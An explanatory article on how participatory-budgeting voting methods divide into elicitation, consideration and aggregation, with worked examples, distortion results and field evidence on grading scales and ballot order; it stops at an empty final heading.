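# Elicitation, Consideration and Aggregation as Separate Parts of a Voting Method

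## What a voting method is made of

A voting method is the procedure that starts with the question put to voters and ends with the announced result. Whoever sets one up has to decide what voters may mark on the ballot, what they see while making up their minds, and how to turn the marked ballots into a result. Gelauff and Goel (2024), in *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, call these three choices elicitation, consideration and aggregation. In a general election, law and custom fix most of these choices in advance. They are easier to study in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on which projects a fixed public budget should fund, because the organisers make all three choices openly for each vote.

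### Participatory budgeting

Porto Alegre, Brazil, started participatory budgeting at the end of the 1980s. More than 7,000 jurisdictions have since adopted it, according to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026). They range from Greensboro, North Carolina, with about $100,000 for each city district, to Paris, which allocated roughly 75 million euros in 2023. The first US process was in a single Chicago ward in 2009, according to *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2020).

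Rey and Maly's (2023) survey, *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*, describes the usual sequence. Residents first propose projects at meetings. The municipality then draws up a shortlist of feasible proposals with a cost for each, residents vote on the shortlist, and the municipality reports on the progress of the winning projects. Some processes have no vote. The early Brazilian ones, for example, typically settled the list through discussion over a series of meetings. Where there is a vote, the voting method covers only that stage and takes the shortlist, the costs and the budget as given.

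Cambridge, Massachusetts, is a typical American case. In *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting*, Han, Ivaniuk and colleagues (2026) explain that residents aged 12 or over may vote on about 20 projects, each with a brief description of its aims and expected benefits but no detailed plan. They give the budget as $1 million a year. The city has since halved it for the thirteenth cycle (Metcalf 2026, *Cambridge halves participatory budgeting to $500,000 as 13th annual cycle kicks off*).

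A vote on which projects to fund differs from a council election because the options have different prices. Every councillor takes up one seat, whereas one expensive project can push out several cheap ones. In principle, voters should therefore judge whole packages of projects. But 20 projects make more than a million possible packages, including those that cost too much, and no resident will compare them all. The ballots in use therefore collect opinions about single projects, and the counting rule has to combine those opinions into a package.

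### Three kinds of ballot

Much of the evidence about ballots comes from the Stanford Participatory Budgeting platform, an online voting system that Goel's group built for that Chicago ward in 2012 and has since offered to other organisers, most of them American. It has three main ballot formats. In their definitions, xᵢⱼ is 1 if voter i selects project j and 0 otherwise, and cⱼ is the cost of project j.

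On a K-approval ballot a voter may select at most K projects, whatever they cost. The only constraint is Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ K. With K = 1 this is the ballot most people know from ordinary elections. It is also the traditional format in American participatory budgeting. (Usage varies a little: Flanigan and Volić reserve the name for ballots on which voters must select exactly K projects. On the Stanford platform K is a ceiling.)

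On a knapsack ballot, a voter may select any number of projects as long as their total cost fits the budget, or Σⱼ cⱼxᵢⱼ ≤ budget. The name comes from a classic puzzle about which items to pack in a bag of limited capacity. The voter faces the same limit as the city, so a ballot is in effect one person's proposal for the whole budget. Goel and colleagues developed the format and ran it as the official ballot in Boston's youth vote in 2016. Reykjavik had been using much the same format since 2012, and Madrid, which calls it a shopping cart, adopted it in 2016. Software can keep the running total on a screen, but voters using paper would have to add up the costs themselves, which is a real obstacle.

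On a K-ranking ballot, a voter ranks up to K projects. Voters on the Stanford platform are supposed to rank by value for money, meaning benefit per dollar, but organisers often simplify the instruction to "preference". A resident who most wants a swimming pool may well think a pedestrian crossing is better value, and would then rank the two differently depending on the wording.

K-approval is still the most common of the three. In Gelauff and Goel's published data, 79 of 124 official ballots use k-approval, 32 use knapsack and 13 use rankings.

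### Greedy counting

For both K-approval and knapsack ballots, the Stanford platform by default adds up the votes for each project, sorts the projects from most votes to fewest, and goes down the list funding each one in turn. This is greedy aggregation, in the computer science sense of taking the best-placed item at each step and never going back to reconsider. Rey and Maly call it the most widely used rule in practice. Ranked ballots must first be converted into totals, and the platform usually does this with a Borda count, which gives a project more points the higher a voter places it.

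The description does not cover what to do when the next project costs more than the money left. Gelauff and Goel give the example of a $100 budget and three projects that cost $70, $50 and $30, listed from most votes to fewest. After funding the first project, the organisers have $30 left. They could skip the $50 project and fund the $30 one, pay for part of the $50 project, or keep the money for next year. The same votes and project order can therefore lead to different spending. From here on, "greedy aggregation" means the version that skips any project that costs more than the remaining money and continues down the list.

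Votes-per-cost aggregation works the same way, except that it sorts projects by votes divided by cost. The two orderings serve different aims. If the aim is to fund as many approvals as possible, a project is worth its number of votes whatever its size, so it makes sense to fill a limited budget by starting with the projects that bring the most votes per dollar. If a project instead benefits its supporters in proportion to its cost, it is worth votes times cost. Its worth per dollar is then its number of votes, so it makes sense to sort by votes alone. Rey and Maly derive the two rules as approximations to these two goals. They find neither measure of satisfaction very convincing, because it is implausible that voters benefit equally from a very expensive project and a very cheap one, or that the benefit rises in exact proportion to cost.

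### The three-part definition

Gelauff and Goel point out that a voting method combines three choices, though it looks like a single choice from a short menu to an organiser filling in the settings of an election. They define elicitation as how votes are drawn from the voter. Consideration determines "what information is exposed (and how prominently)". Aggregation is how the submitted votes result in an allocation of the budget.

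The platform's settings include all three parts. Elicitation covers the choice between K-approval, K-ranking and knapsack, and the value of K. Consideration covers the project descriptions that organisers write and their decisions about whether to display each project's cost and whether to add maps, pictures or videos. Aggregation consists of the counting rule, the tie-breaker and the decision about leftover money.

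Gelauff and Goel say that consideration deserves separate study, but for simplicity they treat it as attached to the elicitation method. Gelauff's slides for a talk the same spring, *Voting in Participatory Budgeting* (2024), put "consideration" in brackets between "elicitation" and "aggregation". Most of the literature uses only two parts. *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting* (Benadè, Nath and colleagues, 2017) separates the input format from the aggregation rule and pairs each format with the best rule for it, so that the formats can be compared fairly. Flanigan and Volić likewise divide the mathematics into the problems of eliciting and aggregating preferences.

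The two-part division is natural for a mathematician. In the standard model, a rule takes the projects, their costs, the budget and the ballots, and returns a set of projects to fund. The model leaves out what voters read beforehand. Han and colleagues partly address this with a model in which each voter receives an imperfect signal, good or bad, about the quality of each project, and votes on that basis. But the signal represents everything that shapes a voter's impression, including campaigns, expert reviews and social media, and most of that is outside the organisers' control.

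The case for a third part is practical. Suppose a city keeps its ballot format and counting rule but prints the costs in larger type. If people now vote differently, something about the method has changed their votes, but a description with only elicitation and aggregation has no good place for it. The larger type isn't part of aggregation, since the counting rule is the same. One could treat it as part of elicitation, as Gelauff and Goel do for convenience, but the question and the permitted answers are also the same. Anyone who grouped layout with format in this way and compared two ballot formats with different layouts could not tell which of the two had changed the votes.

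### The definition in symbols

Gelauff and Goel give their definition in words. To state it formally, let E be the elicitation, C the consideration and A the aggregation rule, and number the voters from 1 to n. Voter i submits the ballot

bᵢ = rᵢ(E, C, A)

and the result is

A(b₁, b₂, …, bₙ).

The response function rᵢ gives the ballot that voter i would hand in when faced with that question, that information and that counting rule. It has the subscript i because it depends on the voter's tastes, knowledge, patience and any inclination to vote tactically. A also needs the costs and the budget as inputs, but they stay fixed throughout and the notation is shorter without them.

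A ballot in this sense differs from a preference, and Rey and Maly urge their colleagues to distinguish the two. The people counting see only the ballot. A voter may fill it in tactically, and even a sincere voter may be unable to fit a complicated opinion into the permitted form. Writing the ballot as a response avoids assuming that each voter has one true ballot that a good enough method would reveal.

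E and C appear only inside the responses, so they can change the result only by changing somebody's ballot. If the larger type leads nobody to vote differently, the result stays the same. A appears twice. It acts on the ballots directly, so a new rule can produce different winners from the same ballots. It may also affect the ballots themselves, if voters know or guess how the count works and vote accordingly. If voters ignore the rule, the response simplifies to rᵢ(E, C).

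Once a vote is over, anyone with the ballots can count them again under as many rules as they like. But the ballots do not show what people would have marked on a different form, or after reading a different description. Finding that out requires new ballots or an assumption about how people would have responded.

### Thirteen voters, four projects

A small invented election is enough to show that each of the three components can change the winners by itself, but not how large such effects usually are. Gelauff and Goel tried to measure their size on real ballots.

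The budget is 100. The projects are a pool (P, which costs 80), a bike path (B, 40), trees (T, 30) and street lights (S, 30). P can't be funded with any other project, since adding even T or S would bring the total to 110. B, T and S together cost exactly 100. The thirteen voters fall into four groups.

| Voters | Ranking | 2-approval ballot | Knapsack ballot | Ranking when costs are prominent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
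| 5 | P, B, T, S | P, B | P | P, B, T, S |
| 4 | B, P, T, S | B, P | B, T, S | B, T, P, S |
| 3 | T, P, S, B | T, P | T, S, B | T, S, P, B |
| 1 | S, P, T, B | S, P | S, T, B | S, T, P, B |

The first combination is 2-approval ballots with greedy aggregation, where each voter selects their two highest-ranked projects. P gets 13 votes, B 9, T 3 and S 1. P comes first and uses 80 of the budget. No other project fits into the remaining 20, so the city builds only the pool.

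Giving the same people knapsack ballots changes only the elicitation. Suppose each voter goes down their ranking and adds every project that still fits the budget. The five who rank P first select it and can afford nothing else. The other eight start with a cheaper project, which leaves too little for P, so they select B, T and S. Each of those three projects now has 8 votes and P has 5, so greedy aggregation funds B, T and S. P has lost eight votes although nobody likes it any less. The votes can be counted as before because a knapsack ballot, like an approval ballot, is a list of selected projects. Goel and colleagues likewise observe that their own scheme has very different elicitation but similar aggregation. The weak point here is the assumption about how people fill in the ballot. A ranking of single projects does not show whether a P supporter would rather have P or the other three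 together, and a real voter with a knapsack ballot might consider that. Changing the ballot also does not always change the result. With 1-approval ballots, P would lead B by 5 votes to 4 and again win alone.

To change the aggregation, we return to the original 2-approval ballots and sort the projects by votes per unit of cost. B has 9/40, or 0.225, P has 13/80, or about 0.163, T has 0.1 and S has about 0.033. B comes first and uses 40 of the budget. P does not fit into the remaining 60, but T and S do, so the winners are again B, T and S.

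Every voter approved P and exactly one other project, so either result gives each voter exactly one project they approved, even though S wins with one vote and P loses with thirteen. The two results tie by number of approvals, but P is far ahead by money spent on approved projects, with 80 for every voter against 40 or 30. The outcome also depends on the rule for leftovers. An organiser who stopped at the first project that did not fit would build the bike path and leave 60 unspent. The recount takes the ballots as fixed, though under this rule the five P supporters would have done better to leave B off theirs.

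The remaining part to vary is consideration. This time the city keeps the 2-approval ballot and the plain greedy count, but moves the costs from small print at the foot of each description to large type beside the project titles. The five P supporters keep their rankings. The other eight notice that the pool costs as much as two bike paths and drop it from second place to third, so they no longer approve it. The last column of the table shows the new rankings. The count is now B 9, T 8, P 5 and S 4. B and T use 70 of the budget, P does not fit in what remains, and S uses the last 30, so the city builds the same three projects as under the knapsack ballot.

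P loses even if only five of the eight voters move it down. Each of them takes one vote from P, which leaves it with 8, while B keeps its 9. If four do, P and B tie at 9 and the tie-breaker decides. If only three do, P still wins alone, and the larger type has changed the vote totals without changing what the city builds.

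## Elicitation: what the ballot asks and permits

When the thirteen voters switched from 2-approval ballots to knapsack ballots, the pool lost eight votes and no longer won. Their preferences had not changed, but the new ballot did not let them choose both the pool and a cheaper project. A ballot format can also change opinions. Someone who has to fit projects into a budget may start to weigh costs they would otherwise have ignored, and think less of the pool as a result. Limits on what voters can express affect votes even when preferences are fixed, and theorists can derive these effects. Testing whether a format changes people's judgement requires experiments, and the results are hard to interpret because these limits usually affect the votes too.

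### What each format can express

Goel and colleagues give a small example of the limit. A city has a budget of $300 and three possible projects: A costs $300, B costs $200 and C costs $100, so it can afford either A alone or both B and C. A is the most beneficial single project, but B and C together are worth more. A voter with this opinion has only one mark on a 1-approval ballot and will naturally give it to A. If every voter shares her opinion and votes honestly, the city builds A, even though they would all prefer B and C.

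Raising K to 2 lets the voter mark B and C, but if the instructions tell her to mark her two favourite projects, she will mark A and B. The instructions, as well as the number of boxes, affect what a ballot can express.

To compare more formats, suppose three voters agree about B and C and differ only in how much they value A. The value of a package is the sum of the values of its projects, and value for money is value divided by cost.

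| Voter | Value of A, B, C | 1-approval | Ranking by value | Ranking by value for money | Knapsack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 8, 6 | A | A, B, C | C, B, A | B, C |
| Ben | 13, 8, 6 | A | A, B, C | C, A, B | B, C |
| Cleo | 16, 8, 6 | A | A, B, C | C, A, B | A |

Cleo wants the city to build A, and the other two voters want B and C. This difference appears in their knapsack ballots but not in their 1-approval ballots or their rankings by value.

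Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Vote Elicitation*, study how to find the winner of an election while asking the voters as little as possible. They treat each question as a partition of the votes that a person might hold, and the answer shows only which part contains that person's vote. A ballot format likewise loses any difference between opinions that lead to the same ballot. One can therefore compute a ballot in format X from a ballot in format Y if any two opinions that lead to the same Y ballot also lead to the same X ballot.

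A full ranking by value passes this test for K-approval at every K, because one can take the top K projects. A K-ranking ballot passes it for approval of any number of projects up to K. An approval ballot does not yield a ranking, because its list of projects has no order. Without an order, a 6-approval ballot also does not yield a 4-approval ballot, since it doesn't show which two projects the voter would drop.

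Rankings by value and by value for money are identical if all the projects cost the same. Otherwise, neither ranking determines the other without more information on how strongly the voter feels. Knapsack ballots and rankings by value for money do not determine each other either, because Ben and Cleo submit the same ranking by value for money but different knapsacks, while Ana and Ben submit the same knapsack but different rankings.

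One can still guess a voter's best package from a value-for-money ranking by going down the list and adding each project that fits. This would give the best package if the city could build part of a project, because one could then cut the last project to size. When projects must be built whole, the guess can be wrong. For Cleo, this method selects C, skips A because only $200 is left, and adds B. That package is worth 14 to her, but A alone is worth 16. Boston relied on this kind of conversion in 2016, when about 90% of some 4,000 voters used a paper ballot and ranked their top four projects by value for money. Goel and colleagues converted these rankings into knapsack votes and got the same winners as from the on-screen knapsack ballots, so errors about individual voters need not change the result.

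If voters wrote down their values for every project, their ballots in all the other formats in the table could be derived from those values. But this is arguably too much work, and cities ask for less, in many different ways. Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) report in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* that Rome has allowed up to three approvals and Warsaw up to fifteen, while Strasbourg has given each voter five points to distribute and Kraków has asked voters to rank three projects. They had 180 students in Zurich vote on the same 24 projects in six different formats. The students found approval and ranking the easiest, and thought that ranking and distributing ten points captured their preferences best. For a real city, they clearly favoured ranking five projects. At least for university students, a more expressive ballot need not be much harder to use.

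Organisers can also ask for something other than the voter's own opinion. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, 2021) builds on a method that asks people both for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, crowds often wrongly say yes. People who know better also tend to know that the mistake is common, while those who make it expect nearly everyone to agree with them. "Yes" therefore gets fewer votes than people predict on average, and the method picks "no". In a test with 720 online participants, who compared countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by price, adding predictions gave more accurate results than applying standard voting rules to the votes alone. The method needs questions with a correct answer, so it doesn't suit choices such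 as whether a neighbourhood should prefer trees or street lights.

### Scoring a format by its best rule

If a city tries knapsack ballots and the result is disappointing, the ballots may have contained too little information, or the counting rule may have used it poorly. *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting* (Benadè et al.) removes this ambiguity by judging each ballot format with the best possible counting rule for it.

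In their model, voter i has a value vᵢ(a) for each project a. Values can't be negative, and each voter's values add up to 1 so that nobody counts for more than anyone else. The welfare of a package is the sum of all the voters' values for all the projects in it. The organisers see only the ballots, which are consistent with many different sets of values. The distortion of a package, given the ballots, is the largest possible ratio

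(welfare of the best affordable package) / (welfare of the chosen package)

over every set of values consistent with those ballots. If the rule uses a lottery, the denominator is expected welfare. The distortion of a rule is its worst result over all possible ballots, and the distortion of a format is the lowest distortion that any rule can achieve with it. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 3 means that the city might be getting only a third of the welfare it could have had.

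An example adapted from their proof shows how badly knapsack ballots can do. A hundred voters consider four projects, each of which costs the whole budget. Each ballot can therefore include only one project, and each project gets 25 votes. Whatever lottery the rule uses, at least one project, say a park, has at most a 25% chance of winning. The ballots are consistent with the park's 25 supporters each valuing it at 1 and the other projects at 0, and with the other 75 voters each valuing their own choice and the park at ½. The park's welfare is then 25 + 75 × ½ = 62.5, and each other project's is 25 × ½ = 12.5. The lottery's expected welfare is at most ¼ × 62.5 + ¾ × 12.5 = 25, so the distortion is at least 62.5 / 25 = 2.5. If the rule had to choose one project outright, another project could have five times the winner's welfare.

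With m projects instead of four, the same construction gives a distortion of at least (m + 1)/2. Picking a project at random, without looking at any ballots, never has a distortion above m, so knapsack ballots can at best halve the worst-case distortion. In the four-project example, a ranking would have helped because 75 people would have put the park second. A threshold approval ballot, on which voters mark every project worth at least some fixed amount to them, would also have helped. With a threshold of 0.4, the park would have had 100 marks and each of the other projects 25.

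The next table gives the main bounds without constant factors. The organisers can fix the threshold or draw it at random before the vote.

| Format | Distortion if the rule may use a lottery | Distortion if it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | m | at least 2ᵐ/√m |
| Ranking by value | between √m and √m · log m | m² |
| Ranking by value for money | between √m and √m · log m | unlimited |
| Threshold approval, fixed threshold | at least √m | at most m² with a threshold of 1/m |
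| Threshold approval, random threshold | between log m / log log m and (log m)² | not studied |

The most surprising entry is probably "unlimited". Suppose that the budget is $100,000, a flower bed costs $1,000 and a playground costs $100,000, and that everyone ranks the flower bed first by value for money. If the city builds the playground, welfare could be zero, because people may have valued only the flower bed. If it builds the flower bed, people may have valued it at 0.01 and the playground at 0.99, so the playground would have produced 99 times as much welfare. This factor grows without limit as the flower bed's cost approaches zero.

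Threshold approval performs best in theory, but it is sensitive to the threshold. With 20 projects, a threshold of 5% of a voter's total value keeps the distortion within the m² bound even without a lottery, but at 5.3% the distortion is unbounded. A voter who values 19 projects equally and the last one at nothing gives each of the 19 about 5.26% of her total value, so at the higher threshold she approves none of them. If every voter has the same values, all the ballots are blank and the organisers may fund the worthless project.

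It is unclear how much weight an organiser should give these results, because they describe what happens as the number of projects grows, and real ballots are short. With constants included, the guarantee proved for random thresholds is 2 + 16(log₂ m)² for m projects. For 16 projects this is 258, far worse than the 16 guaranteed by a lottery without ballots. It becomes better than the lottery's guarantee only at around 1,900 projects. A better proof might improve the constant, but the current theorem is not a reason for a city with 20 projects to prefer one ballot to another.

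Worst-case analysis also ignores how likely the worst case is. It would be unusual for 75% of a city's voters to value the park almost as much as their own choice. To study more typical cases, Benadè and colleagues took real votes from Boston in 2015 and 2016, with ten projects each year, and drew random values consistent with them. They then worked out how each simulated voter would fill in each format. Their distortion-minimising rules without lotteries lost only 2–3% of the possible welfare, and threshold approval lost the least. Knapsack ballots again did worse than the other formats, though by much less than the theory might suggest. The simulated elections had only five to ten voters each, and the researchers tuned the threshold on a separate set of votes, which they acknowledge gave threshold approval an advantage.

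Goel and colleagues prove that knapsack voting maximises welfare, which seems to contradict the table. Their proof assumes that a voter's benefit from a result is exactly the overlap between its spending and the spending on her own ballot, so her ballot contains all the information needed to calculate her benefit. Benadè and colleagues object that people usually get some benefit from projects that did not fit into their knapsack. This is surely true of most residents, who would enjoy a new playground even if they had put the money into trees, but it does not show that the welfare loss is close to the worst case.

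### When equivalent questions get different answers

Both groups assume that a voter's values exist before she sees the ballot and that she reports them accurately on whichever form she gets. Decision theorists call a version of this assumption "procedure invariance", which holds that logically equivalent ways of asking should reveal the same preference.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) showed that it often fails. They compared choice, in which people pick one of two options, with matching, in which people fill in a missing number to make the two options equally attractive. One problem concerned two road-safety programmes. The first would reduce annual casualties to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the second would reduce them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. About two-thirds of the people who had to choose picked the first programme. Other people saw the same problem without the $55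 million figure and had to supply the cost that would make the programmes equally good. All but a few per cent gave a figure below $55 million, which implies that they should prefer the second programme at the actual costs.

Their explanation, contingent weighting, is that people give more weight to the most important attribute (here, lives) when they choose than when they match. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) had people judge gambles either by rating their attractiveness or by naming a buying price. The two methods again produced different preference orders, but the pattern did not fit contingent weighting. They concluded that how people are asked changes the process they use to reach a judgement.

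This does not apply directly to K-approval and knapsack ballots, because they are not equivalent questions. The table of three voters shows that a person with fixed values can answer them differently. K-approval may resemble choice, with costs in the background, while a knapsack ballot forces people to make trade-offs, but a clean test of that difference needs two ballots that allow exactly the same distinctions.

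### Grading from 0 to 2 or from −1 to 1

In evaluative voting, voters grade each candidate on a numerical scale, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Adding 1 to every grade cannot change the winner, so the scales (−1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2) are arithmetically equivalent.

Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017), in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, tried both scales during the first round of the 2012 French presidential election. At five polling stations, 2,340 of the 4,319 voters they invited filled in an approval ballot and a graded ballot for the ten candidates. Voters in Saint-Étienne used (0, 1, 2), those in Louvigny used (−1, 0, 1), and those in Strasbourg used a scale from 0 to 20. After the researchers weighted the ballots to match the national result and added 1 to the Louvigny grades, the average grade was 0.56 in Saint-Étienne and 0.82 in Louvigny. François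 Hollande came first on both scales, but Marine Le Pen came fifth on (0, 1, 2) and eighth on (−1, 0, 1), where she was behind three minor candidates.

Part of this gap arose because the researchers counted a blank as 0, which is the lowest grade on the (0, 1, 2) scale but the middle grade on (−1, 0, 1), so a blank was worth a point more in Louvigny. To avoid this problem, they looked only at candidates whom the voter had approved on the other ballot and had therefore presumably graded. With (−1, 0, 1), about 73% of voters gave the top grade to every candidate they approved, while with (0, 1, 2), about 53% gave the middle grade to at least one candidate they approved. Voters seem to want to give a positive number to candidates they support, and 1 is the only positive number on the (−1, 0, 1) scale.

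Fewer than 4% of voters in either town put two candidates in opposite orders on their approval and graded ballots. The labels seem to have affected how voters turned their opinions into numbers more than whom they preferred. Nobody can reliably work out an approval ballot from a set of grades, because the grade at which approval begins depends on the labels.

The 2017 election allowed a better test. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, randomly assigned scales to voters within the same Strasbourg polling stations, which removed the difference between towns. They also counted blanks as the lowest grade on every scale and told voters so. About 250 people used each of the two three-point scales. After the one-point adjustment, these were some of the average grades:

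| Candidate | (0, 1, 2) | (−1, 0, 1), plus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mélenchon | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Hamon | 1.09 | 1.28 |
| Macron | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| Le Pen | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Dupont-Aignan | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Cheminade | 0.14 | 0.37 |

The negative grade significantly raised the scores of all six minor candidates, including Dupont-Aignan and Cheminade, but made no significant difference to Le Pen's or Macron's. Voters who did not approve of an obscure candidate were often willing to give him the lowest grade when it was 0, but reluctant when it was −1. Most of those who rejected Le Pen gave her the lowest grade whatever its label. The four-point scales produced much the same pattern. In the table, Hamon also overtakes Mélenchon for the lead, but the margins are small and the sample did not represent the country, so this is weak evidence that the label would change a winner.

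A defender of procedure invariance could reply that the two scales were never equivalent for the voters, because a 0 at the bottom of a scale can mean "no support", whereas −1 means "against". That distinction is reasonable, but the organiser still has to deal with people filling in the two forms differently, even though both have the same number of boxes and the same arithmetic.

### Costs under K-approval and knapsack ballots

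The closest equivalent in participatory budgeting is a set of experiments by Goel and colleagues. After people cast their official K-approval vote, the researchers invited them to vote again with a knapsack ballot. The table gives the average cost of a winning project as a share of the budget.

| Election | K-approval | Knapsack |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, 2015 | 27% | 18% |
| New York City District 8, 2015 | 20% | 12% |
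| New York City District 5, 2015 | 18% | 14% |
| Cambridge, 2015 | 15% | 10% |

The average cost of a winning project was lower under knapsack than under K-approval in all four elections, by roughly a fifth to two-fifths. In Boston, which had $1 million to spend, it fell from $270,000 to $180,000. If the winners use up most of the budget, that means funding five or six projects instead of three or four. In Cambridge and District 8, expensive projects also received a smaller share of all votes under knapsack.

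Goel and colleagues interpret this as voters becoming more frugal. They may be right, but the limit on what voters can express would shift votes in the same direction even if their judgements didn't change. An expensive project takes up one mark on a K-approval ballot, like any other project, but on a knapsack ballot it takes the place of several cheap ones, which is how the pool lost its eight votes.

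Goel and colleagues also asked some voters which of two projects gave the community more benefit per dollar, and compared the winning projects with the answers. To score a result, they took a random dollar that it spent and a random dollar that it did not, and subtracted the share of answers favouring the unspent dollar from the share favouring the spent one. Knapsack scored 0.40 against 0.30 in Cambridge, with standard errors of about 0.02. In Boston it scored 0.26 against 0.20, but with standard errors of nearly 0.05, that gap could easily be chance. The comparison also favours knapsack somewhat by design, because a question about benefit per dollar makes people think about cost, as knapsack voting does. Goel and colleagues do not claim that knapsack results are better for society.

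Voters always filled out the knapsack ballot second, and it did not count, so the two ballots differed in more than format. The median voter in Cambridge spent 213 seconds on the K-approval ballot and 115 on the knapsack ballot, presumably because the projects were already familiar. Only 30% of voters in Cambridge and 7% in Boston completed the knapsack ballot, and they may have been unusually interested in budgets.

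The knapsack screen also had a live bar showing how much of the budget the current selection had used. The bar gave voters information in addition to the spending limit, so the fall in costs is not purely an effect of elicitation. Gelauff and Goel, using a larger collection of votes, likewise attribute differences in cost to both the implicit constraints of the method and the explicit constraints of the interface. The limit and the information can be separated, since a paper knapsack ballot has the spending limit without the bar, and a K-approval screen could show a running total without limiting spending.

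## Consideration: what voters see and how prominently

The live budget bar on the knapsack screen belongs to consideration, because it changes what voters see but not what they may mark. Organisers make many decisions of this kind, often without thinking of them as part of the voting method.

### Content and prominence

Consideration covers content and prominence. Content is the facts a voter can get from the ballot and the material that comes with it. Prominence is how easily she comes across each fact. Two ballots differ only in prominence if a patient voter who reads every line and opens every link would learn the same facts from both. Deleting the cost of a swimming pool changes the content, while moving it from the title to a page behind a "details" button changes only the prominence, although the effect is the same for a voter who never presses the button.

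Some platforms offer a choice of project orders, along with the same settings as the Stanford platform for costs, descriptions, maps, images and videos. Most of these settings affect both what voters see and how prominently it appears.

| Setting | Content | Prominence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Does the ballot give it? | Is it beside the title or in small print? |
| Description | Which benefits and drawbacks does it mention? | Is it on the ballot or behind a click? |
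| Map | Does it show where each project would be? | Is it open from the start? |
| Images and video | What do they show, and does every project have them? | How large are they? |
| Project order | Usually nothing | Which project is first, and which is on the last page? |
| Running total | Nothing that voters could not add up themselves | Is there a live bar? |

The order in which projects are listed gives voters information if it is based on something meaningful. For example, voters can learn which candidate has served longest from a ballot ordered by seniority, and what other people like from a list sorted by votes received so far.

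### Three routes to a different vote

In the invented election with thirteen voters, eight people moved the pool from second place to third when the city printed the costs in larger type. They may have missed the small print and not known that the pool cost 80, or they may have known but given the cost little weight until they saw it beside the title. Display can also affect whether people notice an option at all, which could matter a great deal with four hundred projects but is unlikely to matter with four.

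All three routes can produce the same ballots, so the organisers would need to question voters to tell the routes apart. They could ask people who had just voted what the pool costs. If those who saw the small print don't know, the larger type probably worked by informing people. If both groups know the cost equally well and still vote differently, the larger type probably changed how much weight voters gave the cost.

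Organisers could check whether people noticed the options by asking which projects were on the list. In *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, Fairstein, Benade and Gal (2023) asked participants a similar question: which one of four projects had not been on their ballot. They also asked participants to rate how much the map and the project categories had affected their decisions, but people may not know what influenced them.

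### New facts and equivalent descriptions

A voter can rationally change her vote after learning a relevant fact. Suppose the pool is worth 70 to a resident, and each unit of money would bring her a benefit of 1 if the city spent it on something else. She does not know the pool's cost, but thinks 40 and 80 are equally likely. Her expected net benefit is ½ × (70 − 40) + ½ × (70 − 80) = 10, so she approves the pool. If she then learns that it costs 80, her net benefit is −10 and she withdraws her approval, even though her tastes have not changed.

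If she had already read in the small print that the pool costs 80, she would learn nothing new from larger type. The net benefit would still be −10, so her vote should not change. Decision theorists call this description invariance, the assumption that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. Procedure invariance is the same assumption applied to equivalent questions. If a ballot gives the total budget as $1 million, then "$50,000" and "5% of the budget" are equivalent descriptions of a project's cost. Two ballots that list the same projects in different orders are also equivalent if the order has no meaning.

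But a voter who responds to larger type has not necessarily violated description invariance. She may have skipped the small print and learned the cost only from the larger type. She may also take the larger type as a hint that the organisers think cost is especially important for this decision, and acting on that hint could be reasonable. A cleaner test would change the display in a way voters know is meaningless, such as ordering the options by public lottery.

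### California's alphabet lottery

California listed incumbents first in most statewide elections until 1975, when its Supreme Court struck down both that rule and alphabetical order. The legislature replaced them with a lottery in which officials draw the letters of the alphabet in random order. This new "alphabet" determines the order of candidates in the first of the state's 80 Assembly districts, which have roughly equal populations. In each following district, the top name moves to the bottom and the others move up one place. The ballot question (E) and the counting rule (A) are the same in every district, but the order in which voters see the candidates (C) varies.

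Ho and Imai (2008) used this lottery in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* to study 473 candidates in 80 statewide races from 1978 to 2002. Officials draw the letters only after certifying the candidates, so campaigns have little time to adapt. For each candidate, Ho and Imai took the average vote share in the districts that listed the candidate first and subtracted the average share in all the others. They then averaged these differences across races. The table gives some of the average gains from first place in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. For primaries, the gains are shares of the party's vote.

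| Candidates | Primaries | General elections |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 1.89 (0.32) | 0.05 (0.46) |
| Republican | 2.16 (0.46) | −0.06 (0.53) |
| Nonpartisan | 3.44 (0.78) | 1.95 (0.30) |
| Libertarian | 6.59 (1.42) | 0.23 (0.02) |
| Green | 3.15 (1.16) | 0.56 (0.17) |

Being listed first on the ballot had no detectable effect on Democrats' and Republicans' vote shares in general elections, but it raised them by about two percentage points in primaries. For minor parties, even a few tenths of a point in a general election can be a sizeable share of their vote. Ho and Imai compared the runner-up's gain from being listed first with the margin of victory in 59 primaries. In 7 of them, the gain was statistically significant and might have exceeded the margin. The runner-up might have won these races, which include the 2002 Democratic primary for Secretary of State, if the state had listed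 that candidate first on every ballot.

Ho and Imai explain the pattern by the effort of reading. In their model, a voter reads down the list and stops when the expected benefit of considering one more candidate is less than the effort. Suppose she finds the first candidate acceptable. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the next one is better by 5 units, and finding out would take 1 unit of effort. The expected benefit is only 0.5 units, so she votes for the first candidate. With a party label, judging the next candidate would take almost no effort, so she would read on.

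This model fits the larger effects in primaries, where all candidates share a party label, and in nonpartisan races. The effect also grew roughly in line with the number of candidates. The nonpartisan result is harder to interpret because the only nonpartisan office in the data was Superintendent of Education. Voters may have relied on ballot order because there were no party labels or because they knew little about the office.

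If the model is right, ballot order affects votes mainly by changing what voters notice. A voter can then violate description invariance without misjudging any fact she has read, because she reads different parts of two ballots that contain the same information.

### How one draw misled researchers

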